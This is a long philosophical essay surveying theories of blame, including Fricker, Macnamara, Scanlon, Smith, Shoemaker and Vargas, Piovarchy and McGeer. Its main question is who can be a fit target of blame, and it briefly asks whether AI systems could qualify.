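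If the neighbours do feel remorse, they come to see the weekend partly from your point of view. Fricker calls this an increased alignment of moral understandings, and she thinks it is what makes blame worth having. Sometimes the blamer's understanding changes instead. A man who accuses his closest friend of disloyalty may hear that she is entitled to her own opinions and decide that he overreacted. People who blame in this way usually also hope for better behaviour. Fricker cites a 2006 study by Alexander Czopp and colleagues as evidence that confronting people can make them feel bad and correct their behaviour, even when they are accused of racism.

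The neighbours might see nothing wrong in leaving a dog indoors for two days. Fricker develops a suggestion by the philosopher Bernard Williams for such cases. You treat the neighbours as if they already recognised the reason they ignored. If they want your respect, your reproach may trouble them and lead them to recognise that reason. A target of communicative blame therefore needs to care what the blamer thinks and be capable of learning, but need not already accept the moral point at issue. Fricker warns that a father who believes girls should not go to school can use the same pressure on a daughter who wants both an education and his approval.

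She then turns to other kinds of blame. Self-blame follows directly, because a remorseful person blames herself. For blame at a distance, Fricker imagines listening to the news with a friend and hearing that pay talks in France have failed and that lorry drivers may strike. She blames the managers and her friend blames the union leaders. Neither of them is upset, and nobody in France can hear them, but she still finds remnants of communicative blame in their conversation. In blaming the managers, she makes an accusation on the drivers' behalf that they could make with real anger. She is also trying to bring her friend's moral understanding, rather than the managers', closer to her own. Silent blame is simpler to explain, because people can hold back a reproach, just as they can hold back a warning, when it would be risky or useless.

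Fricker makes a good case that these practices are related, but she does not show that every fit target must be capable of remorse. Her method isn't suited to showing this, because she looks for a paradigm on the grounds that some instances of blame may lack one of its basic features. If her blame of the managers makes sense when she has no prospect of reaching them, it is unclear why they must be the sort of people whom blame could reach. The communicative view supports a strict requirement only with the stronger premise that all blame is a message to the wrongdoer.

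### The argument from communication

Coleen Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, defends that premise. She sets out an argument that she finds in Watson, Darwall and Shoemaker, and assumes with them that blame is, in the first place, resentment or indignation. The conclusion is about moral competence, which is the ability to grasp moral considerations and their force, beyond the ability to reason in general. The usual view is that psychopaths can reason but lack moral competence, so they are the people whose status depends most on the argument. In outline it runs as follows:

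1. A fit target is someone who can properly occupy the role of the person whom others blame.
2. Blame is a message to that person in particular, so a fit target can be an addressee.
3. Someone can be an addressee only if she has the capacities to give the message uptake.
4. Uptake of blame requires guilt, which people typically express by apologising and making amends.
5. Guilt requires moral competence, because feeling guilty is a way of appreciating the force of one's own wrongdoing.
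6. A fit target therefore needs moral competence.

The words "in particular" matter in the second step. If Macnamara tells her children to clean their rooms and their grandmother overhears and cleans them instead, the rooms are clean but the children have not done what they were told to do. Macnamara supports the third step with examples of other roles. A groom must be able to make a promise, and a teacher must be able to convey information.

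Unlike Wallace's argument, this one is not about fairness. If it succeeds, blaming someone who lacks moral competence is a mistake even when he never finds out and the blame leaves him no worse off. Macnamara defends it against three challenges.

### Is an unsent message a message?

T. M. Scanlon rejects the second step. Resentment is a state of mind that people often keep to themselves. He accepts that expressing blame may be pointless if the other person can't appreciate it, but he denies that this makes the blame itself inappropriate. Macnamara admits that Watson's word "incipient" points to the difficulty but doesn't resolve it.

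Her own reply is that something can be a message without being sent. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in the garage, because it has content and the function of getting people to act on that content. She borrows her account of functions from the philosophy of biology. The function of hearts is to pump blood because past hearts did so, which helps explain why hearts exist today. Similarly, people still make "No Trespassing" signs because enough passers-by have obeyed them.

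Macnamara argues that resentment passes the same test. Resentment presents someone else as having done wrong. If that person responds with guilt, which presents oneself as having done wrong, they have taken up the resentment's content. When people's faces show resentment, wrongdoers sometimes feel guilty and make amends. Amends keep moral communities together, and people who grow up in such communities learn to care about morality. Only people who care about morality feel resentment. Past resentment therefore helps explain present resentment through the guilt it produced, and resentment that nobody shows has the same function as resentment that people show.

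The distinction between a message and its sending is sound, and it resolves the apparent paradox. But whether resentment is this kind of message depends on its history, for which there is little evidence. Macnamara cites research in which fearful faces produced fear in others, a clear case of one person taking up the content of another's emotion. She grants that she has no such evidence for resentment and guilt, and relies on everyday experience instead. She also cites a study in which angry faces elicited fear, which suggests that resentment may have lasted because it makes people wary of crossing those who feel it. Such wariness requires no moral competence. She notes that someone could propose a form of uptake without moral competence, but she does not answer the proposal because nobody had yet made it in print. Her reply shows how private blame could be a message, but leaves open whether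 the message calls for guilt or only for caution.

### Messages to other people

Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith agree that blame is often a message but deny that it is always addressed to the wrongdoer. Talbert holds that a person can blame someone to affirm her own moral standing, whatever the wrongdoer makes of it. Smith thinks blame includes a desire for acknowledgement from the wrongdoer, the moral community or both. She argues that when people today blame the slaveholders of the American South, they want the community to keep acknowledging the slaveholders' wrongs. If either is right, some targets of blame are not addressees, so they don't need the capacities an addressee needs.

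Macnamara answers that a thing can have one function while someone uses it for another purpose. Propping a door open with a stapler doesn't change what staplers are for. Similarly, a woman can use her blame to rally the neighbours while resentment keeps its function of producing guilt in the wrongdoer. Against Talbert, she adds that people don't decide to feel resentment, so their aims can't determine whom the emotion is for. Against Smith, she argues that the desires in an emotion stay fairly constant across circumstances. Someone facing a charging gorilla still wants to run, even if she knows she should stand still. Macnamara agrees that blame is also for the community, and compares it to an open letter, which has a particular addressee but is there for everyone to read.

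Russell (2017), reviewing McKenna's book, raises a similar objection about expressed blame. Victims of a serious wrong may find dialogue with the wrongdoer pointless or deeply undesirable. They may speak to others instead, hoping to secure their own standing and win support for the norms the wrongdoer broke. Russell thinks there is a good case for treating this as the primary form of expressed blame, particularly when the wrong is grave.

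Macnamara's stapler analogy supports her argument less than it seems to, because a stapler can still prop a door open when there is no paper to fasten. Similarly, if a victim tells her story to the neighbours because she needs them to believe her, the wrongdoer's inability to feel guilt is no obstacle. Her resentment may be unable to perform its original function, but nothing has gone wrong with what she is doing.

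Macnamara also argues that to blame someone is to hold him responsible, and that holding someone responsible is always something one person does towards another. The second step is true when a victim demands an explanation. It is less obvious when she wants never to hear from the wrongdoer again, though she surely still blames him. Macnamara has shown that her view is consistent with her critics' cases, but she has not established that the second step holds for all blame, as her argument requires.

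### Blaming people who will never listen

Talbert's other objection is that blame can be appropriate even when it has no hope of moving the wrongdoer. Prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely condemned their murderers, and he denies that their failure to move hardened executioners made the condemnation pointless. He finds it strange to think that only the remote possibility of a last-minute change of heart made it appropriate. If that possibility is irrelevant, blame could be just as appropriate towards someone incapable of a change of heart.

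Watson answers that people can be unreachable in different ways. A Nazi or a mafioso occasionally returns to morality, because he has kept some concern for some people or values. A psychopath, as Watson understands the condition, has nothing to return to. He adds that blaming a psychopath is a problem because it makes no sense to address moral demands to him at all, not because he is unlikely to change. Macnamara thinks the answer depends on this second point, and she explains it using J. L. Austin's work on how speech acts go wrong. In one of Austin's examples, someone promises a donkey a carrot. Even if she delivers the carrot, something was wrong with the promise, because one can't make promises to a donkey. Blaming someone without moral competence is the same kind of mistake, and his failure to respond is only a symptom of it. He can't fill the role that blame puts him in, whereas the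 guards could fill it but did so badly.

This is a good answer to the objection as Talbert put it, because it explains how blame can fail to move someone without being misplaced. But it relies heavily on the third step, about eligibility for roles, and Macnamara accepts that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible. Her examples are roles in which people have to do something. Roles in which a person mainly has things done for him require much less. A newborn can be an heir, and an unconscious man can be a surgeon's patient. A critic could say that a target of blame is more like an heir than a groom, because he must have done wrong in a way that shows ill will, but his eligibility doesn't depend on whether he can answer for it now.

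### Blaming the dead

Blaming the dead is a test case for this suggestion. People blame Nero, the slaveholders and their own late parents, usually without any sense that they are making a mistake. Yet the dead can't feel guilty or make amends, so Macnamara's argument implies that blaming them is misplaced.

She accepts this consequence and tries to explain why it seems wrong. Resentment has a backward-looking side, because it presents someone as having shown ill will. This can be accurate about a dead man, who was a responsible agent when he acted. She thinks people notice that it is accurate and overlook that he is no longer there to be addressed. She also advises caution about intuitions in unusual cases, since normally anyone who can show ill will can also respond to blame for it.

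On McKenna's account of blaming the dead, a daughter's blame of her late father consists in how she would respond to him if they were face to face. Russell thinks this hypothetical is unnecessary once we separate whether she is right to blame him from whether, how and to whom she should express her blame. She may be right to blame him even though she can no longer tell him so.

Russell's answer fits ordinary practice better, since people blame the dead often enough that a theory should be reluctant to treat all such blame as a mistake. Defenders of the argument from communication could amend it to require the capacity for uptake only at the time of the wrong. The father would then be a fit target, but someone who never had moral competence would not. This changes the argument, however, because if the target doesn't have to be able to receive the message when it is sent, the capacity to receive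 it must matter for some other reason.

McKenna's theory offers another defence of the moral competence requirement. Macnamara notes that McKenna uses the communicative nature of blame to argue that blaming people without moral competence misrepresents them, because they have not shown the relevant kind of ill will. A letter has meaning because its writer knew a language, and it keeps that meaning after the writer dies. Similarly, a father's cruelty to his daughter has its meaning when he acts, because he can understand how she will take it. This defence is more promising than Macnamara's, since it doesn't require an addressee who can still reply. But it needs a reason to think that only agents who understand blame can show real ill will, and critics such as Talbert would dispute that.

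### Must the wrongdoer feel guilty?

The fourth step of the argument, that uptake requires guilt, has had less attention. Macnamara treats it as generally agreed. Fricker would also accept shame or another emotion in place of remorse, if it involved the same understanding of the wrong. Both expect the wrongdoer to feel something. This expectation matters for people whose emotions are blunted and for AI systems that can write an apology but may feel nothing.

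Suppose one of the dog-sitting neighbours takes medication that dulls his feelings. He sees that he broke a promise and that the dog suffered for it. He admits this without prompting, pays for a dog walker for a month, and never again agrees to a job he won't do. His wife feels wretched all evening but forgets the dog again at Easter. Most dog owners would think the husband had responded better, and it would be odd to tell him he hadn't taken in their complaint.

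Changed conduct alone would not be enough. If he walked the dog only to get his plants watered, the owner would have the walks but no acknowledgement. Macnamara's example of the untidy rooms supports this, since she wanted her request to be her children's reason for cleaning them. The husband likewise has to change because he recognises that he did wrong. Guilt is useful evidence of this recognition, as someone pained by what he did probably means his apology. Other evidence can include the trouble he goes to and how he behaves when nobody is checking.

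Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly observes that I may have no reason to blame someone for an objectionable attitude towards me if she is already reproaching herself and trying to change. Her self-reproach shows that she recognises I deserve better. Self-reproach usually hurts, but on Smith's explanation this recognition, rather than the pain, makes further blame unnecessary.

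Whether the husband's response lacks anything depends on the kind of message he received. If it was a demand, as Watson and Darwall think, he can comply by acknowledging the wrong and putting it right. If it was also an invitation to share the owner's feelings, as Shoemaker thought in 2007, he has not accepted it. Some reproaches clearly are invitations. Between spouses, for example, a correct apology made without any feeling can hurt the wronged person again. But a customer who complains to a careless builder rarely wants him to share her distress. It seems more plausible that certain relationships call for felt guilt than that every fit target of blame must be capable of it.

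The argument from communication can survive this change. Nobody can sincerely acknowledge a wrong without seeing it as a wrong, so uptake would still require some moral competence even if it didn't require guilt. That competence would be close to what Wallace asks for, an understanding of moral reasons and the ability to act on them. The husband would have it, but a neighbour who could only work out which apology would get his plants watered would not.

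## Blame as a change in a relationship

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argues that people blame someone by changing their relationship with him in response to what his conduct reveals. On this view, blame requires neither a particular emotion nor a message to the wrongdoer. A woman who stops confiding in a disloyal friend may blame him even if she isn't angry and never tells him why.

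On this account, blaming someone takes two steps. The first is to judge that he is blameworthy, which means judging that his action shows something about his attitudes to others that impairs the relations they can have with him. The second is to revise one's intentions, expectations and other attitudes towards him in ways that this judgement makes appropriate. Someone who takes only the first step has not blamed anyone, so the robber who sees that his accomplice did wrong, but thinks no worse of him and carries on as before, does not blame him.

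### The friend at the party

Scanlon's main example is a friend called Joe. *The Structure of Blame and its Relation to the Moral Emotions* (Yashinsky, 2017) works through the case in detail. You learn that some acquaintances made cruel jokes about you at a party last week. Joe was there, and he laughed heartily and joined in rather than defending you or even keeping a stony silence. He also revealed embarrassing things you had told him in confidence.

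For Scanlon, a friendship consists of attitudes that two people have towards each other. Friends intend to help each other, spend time together and keep each other's secrets. They are glad when things go well for the other, and they act from affection and not only from duty. Suppose your friend Joe tells people your secrets to get a laugh. He may not have wanted to hurt you, but your claim to have them kept did not matter enough to him to stop him, so the friendship is not what you thought it was.

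Until last week you intended to tell Joe about your life, took his friendly remarks at face value and hoped that things would go well for him. If you blame him, you might give up the intention to confide in him, treat what he says with some reserve and care less about his successes. Eugene Chislenko notes that, on Scanlon's account, blame can also add intentions, such as to complain to Joe or demand an apology. How much you should change depends on why Joe did it. If he acted from malice, you may have reason to end the friendship. If he went along with the others uneasily, you might remain friends but keep your secrets to yourself.

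The blog post *Blame vs. Forgiveness* (2007) suggests that, if blame is a change in a relationship, someone who forgives still judges the other person blameworthy but chooses to restore the relationship. In a draft quoted in the post, Scanlon, following Hieronymi, says that forgiveness is warranted only if the wrongdoer acknowledges the wrong and takes steps to make the relationship acceptable again.

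Joe can't reasonably complain if you stop confiding in him. Mason explains in *Blame: Taking it Seriously* (2011) that Joe had a claim to your trust only while you recognised each other as friends, and that he undermined that condition himself. In this sense he deserves your response, although you are not trying to make him suffer or to improve his behaviour. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon calls it morally repellent to think that a wrongdoer's loss can be good in itself. But he now accepts that some reactions can be appropriate simply because of what a person is like or has done, so he can speak of desert without accepting Portmore's stronger notion of it.

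### The moral relationship

People also blame strangers, with whom they have no friendship to revise. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in what he calls the moral relationship, whether or not they have met. Just as a mother ought to have certain intentions towards her child because she is the child's mother, even if she doesn't have them, rational agents ought to intend not to harm or mislead one another and to help when they easily can. They should also be glad when things go well for others, and be open to trusting them, making agreements and perhaps becoming friends.

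A wrongdoer can forfeit only some of this. Other people may refuse to make agreements with him or enter other relations that depend on trust. They may withhold small favours and stop taking pleasure in his successes. But he keeps his basic moral rights, so they still must not hurt or kill him, must help him if he is in dire need, and must keep their promises to him. Scanlon allows that special circumstances such as self-defence sometimes justify overriding these rights, but he denies that bad character suspends them in general.

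Yashinsky gives the example of a shopper who tramples you in a rush for discounted goods. If he later drops something at the checkout, you need not pick it up for him. You may hope that he misses the bargain and rule him out as a future friend. If he had done nothing wrong, ruling him out would be a kind of prejudice. So people normally extend some goodwill to strangers, and they can withdraw it.

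Mason thinks this is too little for serious wrongs. In her example, Jack abused Joan's daughter for years and escaped punishment by hiring the best lawyer in the county. Joan sees him stumble drunk into a swimming pool. She is an excellent swimmer but can't bring herself to rescue him, so she alerts someone else. Even if Jack keeps his right to be saved, Mason doubts that he forfeits only other people's trust, small favours and good wishes. Scanlon's limits plausibly restrict what people may do to Jack, but they are a less plausible measure of Joan's blame, since refusing to befriend him or wish him well would hardly express what she holds against him.

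### What might be missing

Wallace makes a more general complaint, that Scanlon's account "leaves the blame out of blame", and Susan Wolf has called blame of Scanlon's kind "wimpy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace thinks that blame involves opprobrium, or harsh condemnation, which talk of impaired relationships doesn't capture.

The account allows for anger but denies that blame requires it. Yashinsky defends this with an example from *Huckleberry Finn*. Tom Sawyer helps Huck free the runaway slave Jim, but hides that Jim is already free and drags out the escape for the sake of an adventure. Even if Huck knows Tom too well to be surprised and feels no resentment, he can still see that Tom exploited him and Jim, and keep more distance from Tom because of it. Keeping his distance is more than a judgement about Tom, and it may affect Tom more than an outburst that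 Huck forgot the next day.

Wallace could reply that Huck has merely changed his dealings with Tom without blaming him. Wallace argues that people who value moral norms are upset when someone violates them. Yashinsky objects that this is a claim about valuing and doesn't settle what blaming is. The disagreement is partly about the word "blame". In his 2025 introduction, Scanlon writes that blame can involve many different reactions and that he no longer sees any point in arguing about what it really is, though he still thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to changes in relationships. This concession makes Wallace's complaint much weaker, but it also limits what Scanlon's account can tell us about fit targets, because an agent might be a fit target of withdrawn friendship without being a fit target of anger.

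Wolf's other objection is that people can blame one another without damaging their relationship. She has in mind a hot-headed but loving family. Suppose a brother returns his sister's car with an empty tank. She shouts at him, he shouts back, and by dinner they are laughing about it. The sister blames him, but she never thinks that anything is wrong between them or that she has reason to treat him differently.

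Scanlon could point out that the sister formed an intention to complain, which is one of the changes he mentions in Joe's case. But in this family, shouting about an empty tank is a normal part of the relationship, so it is hard to see the shouting as a revision of that relationship. Wolf's example suggests that a burst of anger can sometimes be enough for blame, which fits Scanlon's later view better than his original one.

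George Sher objects that people also blame strangers, as most victims of car theft do. Scanlon can reply that thief and victim still stand in the moral relationship, but Sher doubts that this relationship, even if it exists, helps to explain the blame. The owner seems to blame the thief for taking her car with no regard for her, and saying that he has also impaired their relationship as rational agents adds little. Relationships do help to explain why the same act can matter more when a friend does it. If a stranger at the party had laughed at the jokes about you, you would have had much less to reconsider.

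Portmore objects that we can blame the dead without changing any relationship with them. Scanlon's account can cover some of these cases. A daughter who learns that her late father lied to her for years may stop defending his memory and come to see her childhood differently. But we have almost no relationship with Nero to revise. Yashinsky accepts this and says that we can criticise Nero or think badly of him, but that it would be odd to say we blame him. Most people would probably find that answer odder than saying that they blame Nero.

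Angela Smith's example of a criminal's mother, which counted against Sher's theory of blame, can also be used against Scanlon's. Suppose the mother judges that her son's crime and his lies about it have damaged their relationship. She no longer expects him to look after her in old age, feels grief where she used to feel pride, and visits him in prison every week. Her attitudes have changed because of what he did, but she may not blame him. Scanlon could say that her visits don't count because they show more concern for her son, whereas blaming someone involves withdrawing something. But she has also withdrawn an expectation, perhaps out of resignation. For Smith, changed attitudes amount to blame only if they also express protest against the wrong.

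### Blame and withdrawn reliance

People also change their expectations of things that they don't blame. Someone whose drill keeps jamming stops using it and buys another. She may say that the drill is to blame for a crooked shelf, but this is only causal blame. If she also stops confiding in Joe because he has let her down, we need to explain why this is blame when her similar response to the drill is not.

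You can stop relying on someone without blaming them, or blame them and still rely on them. Suppose a friend in the early stages of dementia starts repeating your secrets. You might stop telling him things, just as you did with Joe, without blaming him. You might also blame an accountant for spreading rumours about you but still rely on her figures because she never gets them wrong.

Yashinsky distinguishes blame from prudence. You might avoid someone because his gloomy mood affects yours, or hesitate to make plans with someone who is always late, without thinking either of them lacks regard for you. You might also keep secrets from Joe only to stop them from spreading. To blame him, you must be responding to the lack of regard his behaviour showed.

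Yashinsky also imagines a society in which everyone has a public moral score, and high scores bring status and material benefits. People there treat one another well. But if a neighbour refrains from harming you only to protect his score, you have reason to see your relationship with him differently, however reliable he is, whereas reliability is all you need from a drill.

Mason adds that changed intentions express blame only if they respond to Joe as someone who violated a legitimate demand. Otherwise they may express only regret. She makes the same point about sadness. Scanlon had said that he might respond to Joe by just feeling sad, and Mason replies that sadness is the wrong kind of feeling because it isn't directed at a person. She imagines Joe's indulgent mother overhearing the jokes and telling him to stop because they make his friend sad. This draws attention to an unfortunate result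 of Joe's behaviour and away from the fact that he wronged someone. If his friend comes to see it the same way, the mother has shielded Joe from blame.

With these additions, Scanlon's account can separate Joe from the drill. Someone who stops relying on an agent blames it only if she stops because she thinks its failure showed too little regard for a claim that she or someone else had on it. The drill isn't capable of regard for anyone, and the friend with dementia may care about you as much as ever. Mason's condition also helps with the case of the criminal's mother, who may have given up an expectation because it was no longer realistic, without holding it against her son that he didn't meet it.

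### Who can be a party to a relationship

Scanlon also considers relationships with companies and animals. According to Altehenger and Menges's *The point of blaming AI systems*, he holds that an agent can be a party to a relationship if it can make decisions and can regularly and non-accidentally conform to the relationship's standards. He offers this as a sufficient condition, so an agent that fails it might still qualify in another way. Conformity by luck does not meet the condition. A dog that stays off the sofa because its owner trained it to conforms non-accidentally, but one that is too small to climb up does not.

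Scanlon gives the example of a ferry company whose ship has an accident with many casualties. People normally trust such a company to carry them safely, and the accident may give them grounds to suspend that trust, for instance by revoking the company's licence. Whether this is blame should depend on what went wrong. If managers skipped inspections to keep to the timetable, the company gave too little weight to its passengers' lives, and revoking the licence can be a response to that. If the ship had a crack that no inspection could have found, the authorities might still keep the company's other ships in port, but only as a precaution.

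Scanlon also discusses pets, which many people keep for a close relationship. Altehenger and Menges add that an owner expects her pet not to harm her, and that if it does, she may reasonably want to spend less time playing with it. They count this as a form of blame. A dog can probably meet Scanlon's condition, since it chooses what to do and can learn house rules. But it doesn't understand that its owner has a claim not to be bitten, so on Mason's stricter view, the owner's coolness towards the dog is closer to disappointment or caution than to blame.

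Altehenger and Menges argue that some AI systems also meet the condition. They treat a user's decision to stop relying on such a system as blame, although the user could just be giving up on a faulty tool, as with a jammed drill.

The test is more demanding for some relationships than for others. The standards of friendship include affection and acting for the right reasons, so an agent that only behaved like a friend would not meet them. A ferry company does not need to feel affection for its passengers, but it must be able to put their safety ahead of its timetable. The standards need not be moral. In an example from Scanlon, quoted by Portmore, a mafioso blames an associate for breaking the code of silence, although the associate had good moral reasons to speak. The moral relationship is more demanding because it holds only among rational agents, who must be able to give weight to other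 people's claims, so a dog that bites a stranger has not impaired a relationship of this kind.

Even for the moral relationship, the test is easier to pass than most of the tests that Wallace, Portmore and Macnamara propose. The target need not be able to feel guilty or to reply to a reproach. Scanlon also denies that blame requires control. He thinks that when it is appropriate to blame people, this is generally because of certain features of their minds, which they don't control. Hieronymi's ruthless coworker, who can't treat people with proper regard, would therefore be a fit target.

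This is plausible for friendship, since her colleagues don't wrong her if they stop confiding in her. It is less clear that everyone may withhold ordinary kindness from someone who never had a chance to learn better. That is a much greater loss, and it begins to resemble the sanctions that worried Wallace. Scanlon himself allows that some forms of blame may require control even if changes in relationships do not.

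## Blame as protest, signal and moral training

On Angela Smith's view, a criminal's mother who lowers her expectations of her son doesn't blame him unless she is also protesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Smith's theory as functional, meaning that it identifies blame by what it does rather than by any particular feeling or belief. Wang (2022), in *How Blame Functions*, borrows Portmore's comparison that blame, on such theories, is more like a mousetrap than a diamond. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whatever it is made of, and an angry letter and a cold silence can both be blame if they do the same job.

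McKenna and Fricker also explain blame by its function, but they find that function mainly in an exchange with the wrongdoer. Other philosophers think much of blame's function is to serve victims, onlookers or the community, so it can succeed even if the wrongdoer never replies.

### Protest

Suppose a landlord repairs his other tenants' boilers within a day but leaves one woman without heating all winter. His conduct implies that it is acceptable to treat her like this. Smith and Talbert (2012), in *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*, hold that when we blame someone, we reject such an implied claim. Wang adds that people protest even when nobody has denied their moral standing. If a friend puts the worst interpretation on something you said, you can object without supposing she thinks you deserve no respect.

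Smith and Talbert differ over whom the protest is for. Smith thinks blame's more basic aim is to register that the victim did not deserve the treatment, and its secondary aim is to get the wrongdoer or others to acknowledge this. Talbert, whom Wang quotes, thinks this kind of expression "is meant largely for the protestor and for his fellow sufferers". If the landlord laughs at the tenant's complaint, she has not changed his mind, but she has still refused to accept his view of her.

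This helps to answer people who dismiss angry blame as counterproductive. Wang describes Yue, who belongs to a disadvantaged group and blames members of a more privileged group for racial injustice. Her blame is unlikely to improve their behaviour, because complaints like hers don't get a fair hearing in their social circles, but Wang argues that it may still succeed as a protest. The two aims can even conflict, because Yue might persuade more people if she played down how wrong their conduct was, but she would then be protesting against less than the actual wrong.

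On a protest theory of blame, a fit target must be able to act in ways that imply something about how others may be treated. A landslide cannot do this, even if it destroys a tenant's flat. But the target need not be able to feel guilty or understand the protest, which is why Talbert thinks even psychopaths can be fit targets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two difficulties for protest theories. The first is that we may be unable to define protest without mentioning blame, which would make the theory circular. One way out is to find cases of protest without blame. Menges, in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, mentions Martin Luther King and Gandhi as possible examples of people who fought wrongs without blaming anyone. If they did, we can understand protest independently of blame. But then protesting against what someone did is not enough to count as blaming him, and protest theorists must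 explain what else blame involves.

The second difficulty is that protest is normally expressed, while people can blame silently. Workers who privately think their conditions are unfair have not yet protested against them. Talbert's view offers a partial answer, since a tenant who silently resents her landlord may be resisting the thought that she deserves no better. This is less convincing for someone who never had that thought. Defenders could count every inward rejection of a wrong as a protest, but the word would then cover almost any disapproval. Someone who learns that her brother-in-law swindles pensioners may despise him too much to argue with him, even in her head. She blames him, but calling this protest seems forced.

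### Signalling commitment to norms

Shoemaker and Vargas (2019) complain in *Moral torch fishing* that every leading theory of blame needs "ungainly fixes" to deal with counterexamples. They think this is because the theories look for a content that all blame shares. In their view, blame is unified by its function of signalling the blamer's commitment to a set of norms. In Wang's example, Ben blames a friend for a racist joke about Asian-Americans. Anyone who sees this can infer that Ben opposes such racism, can recognise it when it is presented as humour, and has some goodwill towards the people it targets.

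In *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, Piovarchy explains why such signals are useful by describing games in which players can contribute to a common pot. Suppose two players have £10 each, and the organiser increases their contributions by half and divides the total equally between them. If both contribute everything, they end up with £15 each. If only one does, she ends up with £7.50 and the other with £17.50. If neither does, they keep £10 each. Each player does better by holding back, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both hold back than if both contribute.

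Piovarchy thinks that many moral norms, such as those about paying taxes and keeping contracts, help people in situations where most will cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. A few cheats can start a collapse in cooperation, because someone who gives up after seeing three people cheat becomes the fourth, which may be enough to make someone else give up. Someone who blames a cheat assures others that she will follow the norm herself and that she won't tolerate people who break it.

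But cheats also have reason to say they disapprove of cheating. A signal is informative only if people who have the relevant quality are more likely to send it than people who lack it. Suppose half the people in a village are committed to not stealing. If everyone is equally likely to condemn a thief, hearing Anna condemn him doesn't change the 50% chance that she is committed. If 80% of committed villagers condemn him and only 20% of the others do, hearing her condemn him raises that chance to 80%.

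An engineering degree is good evidence of competence because it is hard for an incompetent person to get one. Blame can be evidence of what a person cares about in a similar way. Blaming someone can be unpleasant, can provoke retaliation, and may mean giving up the benefits of dealing with him. A person who cares about theft has a reason to accept these burdens that an indifferent person lacks. Piovarchy stresses that the signal depends on this difference between the two people, so blame can be a costly signal even if it also benefits the blamer.

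Some blame, however, carries almost no risk for the blamer. Wang contrasts an employee who blames her employer, and may lose her job, with someone who blames a serial killer. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* argues more generally that expressions of blame are often what economists call cheap talk, but can act as costly signals where people's moral views differ. Blaming a serial killer reveals little about the blamer but is still blame, so how much a response reveals about the blamer can't determine whether it is blame.

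Secret blame is a harder case. An employee who resents her manager for taking credit for her work, but hides it completely, signals nothing. Wang answers that blame can malfunction and still be blame, as a broken clock is still a clock. On Wang's own theory, blame has a cluster of functions that includes protest, communication and signalling. A response is blame if it is disposed to serve enough of these functions in a wide enough range of circumstances. The employee's resentment meets this condition if she would have shown it had she been less afraid.

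This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the signal less important. She has only a tendency to signal, and she has it because she is angry about what her manager did. A philosopher who identifies blame with anger could say that her anger is the blame, and that signalling is one of anger's uses.

Insincere blame raises the opposite problem, because there is a signal but apparently no blame. A politician who doesn't care about tax evasion may denounce tax evaders so convincingly that voters trust him. If sending the signal were enough for blame, he would be blaming the evaders, but most people would say he is only pretending to blame them.

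Piovarchy's account of hypocrisy explains what is wrong with the politician's performance, even if it doesn't settle whether the performance is blame. The politician's signal is dishonest because he lacks the commitment it advertises. A signal can be sincere and still be dishonest in this sense, as when an adulterer is furious about other people's affairs. If such signals become too common, observers stop relying on blame, which gives everyone an interest in challenging hypocrites. Piovarchy uses this to explain why many people who see nothing wrong with gay sex object to a pastor who condemns it, and object even more if he has it himself. It also explains why critics who admit to the same fault usually meet less hostility, since they are no longer suggesting that others can rely on them.

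Blame's signalling function doesn't by itself determine who can be a fit target, because the signal is about the blamer. Victoria McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, mentions that some societies have put animals on trial. A town that tried a pig for killing a child might have shown how seriously it took killing, but the pig would not have been a fit target. Wang notes that Shoemaker and Vargas's theory is compatible with limits on blame's content. The theory seems to need such limits, for example a requirement that blame present its target as having violated a norm the target could understand.

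Wang suggests that what someone needs to be a fit target of blame depends on which of blame's functions matters in the context. A wedding ring normally shows that its wearer is married, but on a model in a fashion show it is decoration, and her marital status is irrelevant. Similarly, when friends blame each other hoping to sort things out, it matters whether they can listen and reply. When a worker blames a powerful boss who would never listen to her, protest and signalling may matter more. This assumes that responsible agency varies with context and comes in degrees, and Wang grants that both assumptions need further defence. The suggestion is plausible as an account of which responses are worthwhile, but it is less plausible that someone becomes more or less of a responsible agent because the people around him want something different from blaming him.

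### Training

Blame can also change the person blamed. Smart thought this was its purpose, and that we should blame people for faults that threats, promises or punishment can influence. On this view, a teacher has reason to blame a pupil for not revising if blaming him will get him to revise. The view seems to give her no reason to blame him if he is leaving school tomorrow and nobody else will hear.

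According to Wang, Manuel Vargas instead justifies the whole practice of holding people responsible by how it improves their moral capacities and cultivates better agents over time. Improving someone's moral capacities is a deeper change than improving their conduct. A speed camera may slow drivers down only where they expect to find one. People who grow up hearing others blame reckless drivers may learn to notice a child at the kerb and to see her safety as a reason to slow down. Each act of blame doesn't have to improve someone. The teacher can blame the departing pupil because a practice of blaming such failures helps people become more responsible.

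McGeer goes further, arguing that people need the practice to develop and keep the capacities that make them responsible. She starts from a puzzle for theories like Wallace's, on which a blameworthy person was able to respond to moral reasons but failed to. A fragile glass sometimes survives a fall by chance, and if a person's failure to respond to a reason was also chance, it seems wrong to blame her for it. Attributing the failure to laziness raises the question of whether she was able to overcome her laziness. If she wasn't, she couldn't help it. If she was, we still need to explain why she didn't, and the explanation may again be chance.

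McGeer thinks the puzzle arises partly because philosophers treat the capacity to respond to reasons as a built-in feature, like the structure that makes glass fragile. She proposes that it is more like a skill, and calls her theory the Scaffolding View because resentment, indignation and similar attitudes help people develop and maintain that skill. She thinks adults still need this support, although scaffolding on a building is temporary.

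Blame may help a child develop the foresight it presumes. For example, a nine-year-old tells her class that a boy's parents are getting divorced, and he bursts into tears. Her father says, "You should have known that would hurt him." She hadn't thought about it, and her ability to foresee such things may be limited. But because he treats her as someone who could have foreseen it, she tries to work out what she missed. The next time she hears private news, she may think before she repeats it. After enough experiences like this, she has the ability her father presumed. If he had told her she was too young to understand, she would have had less reason to try.

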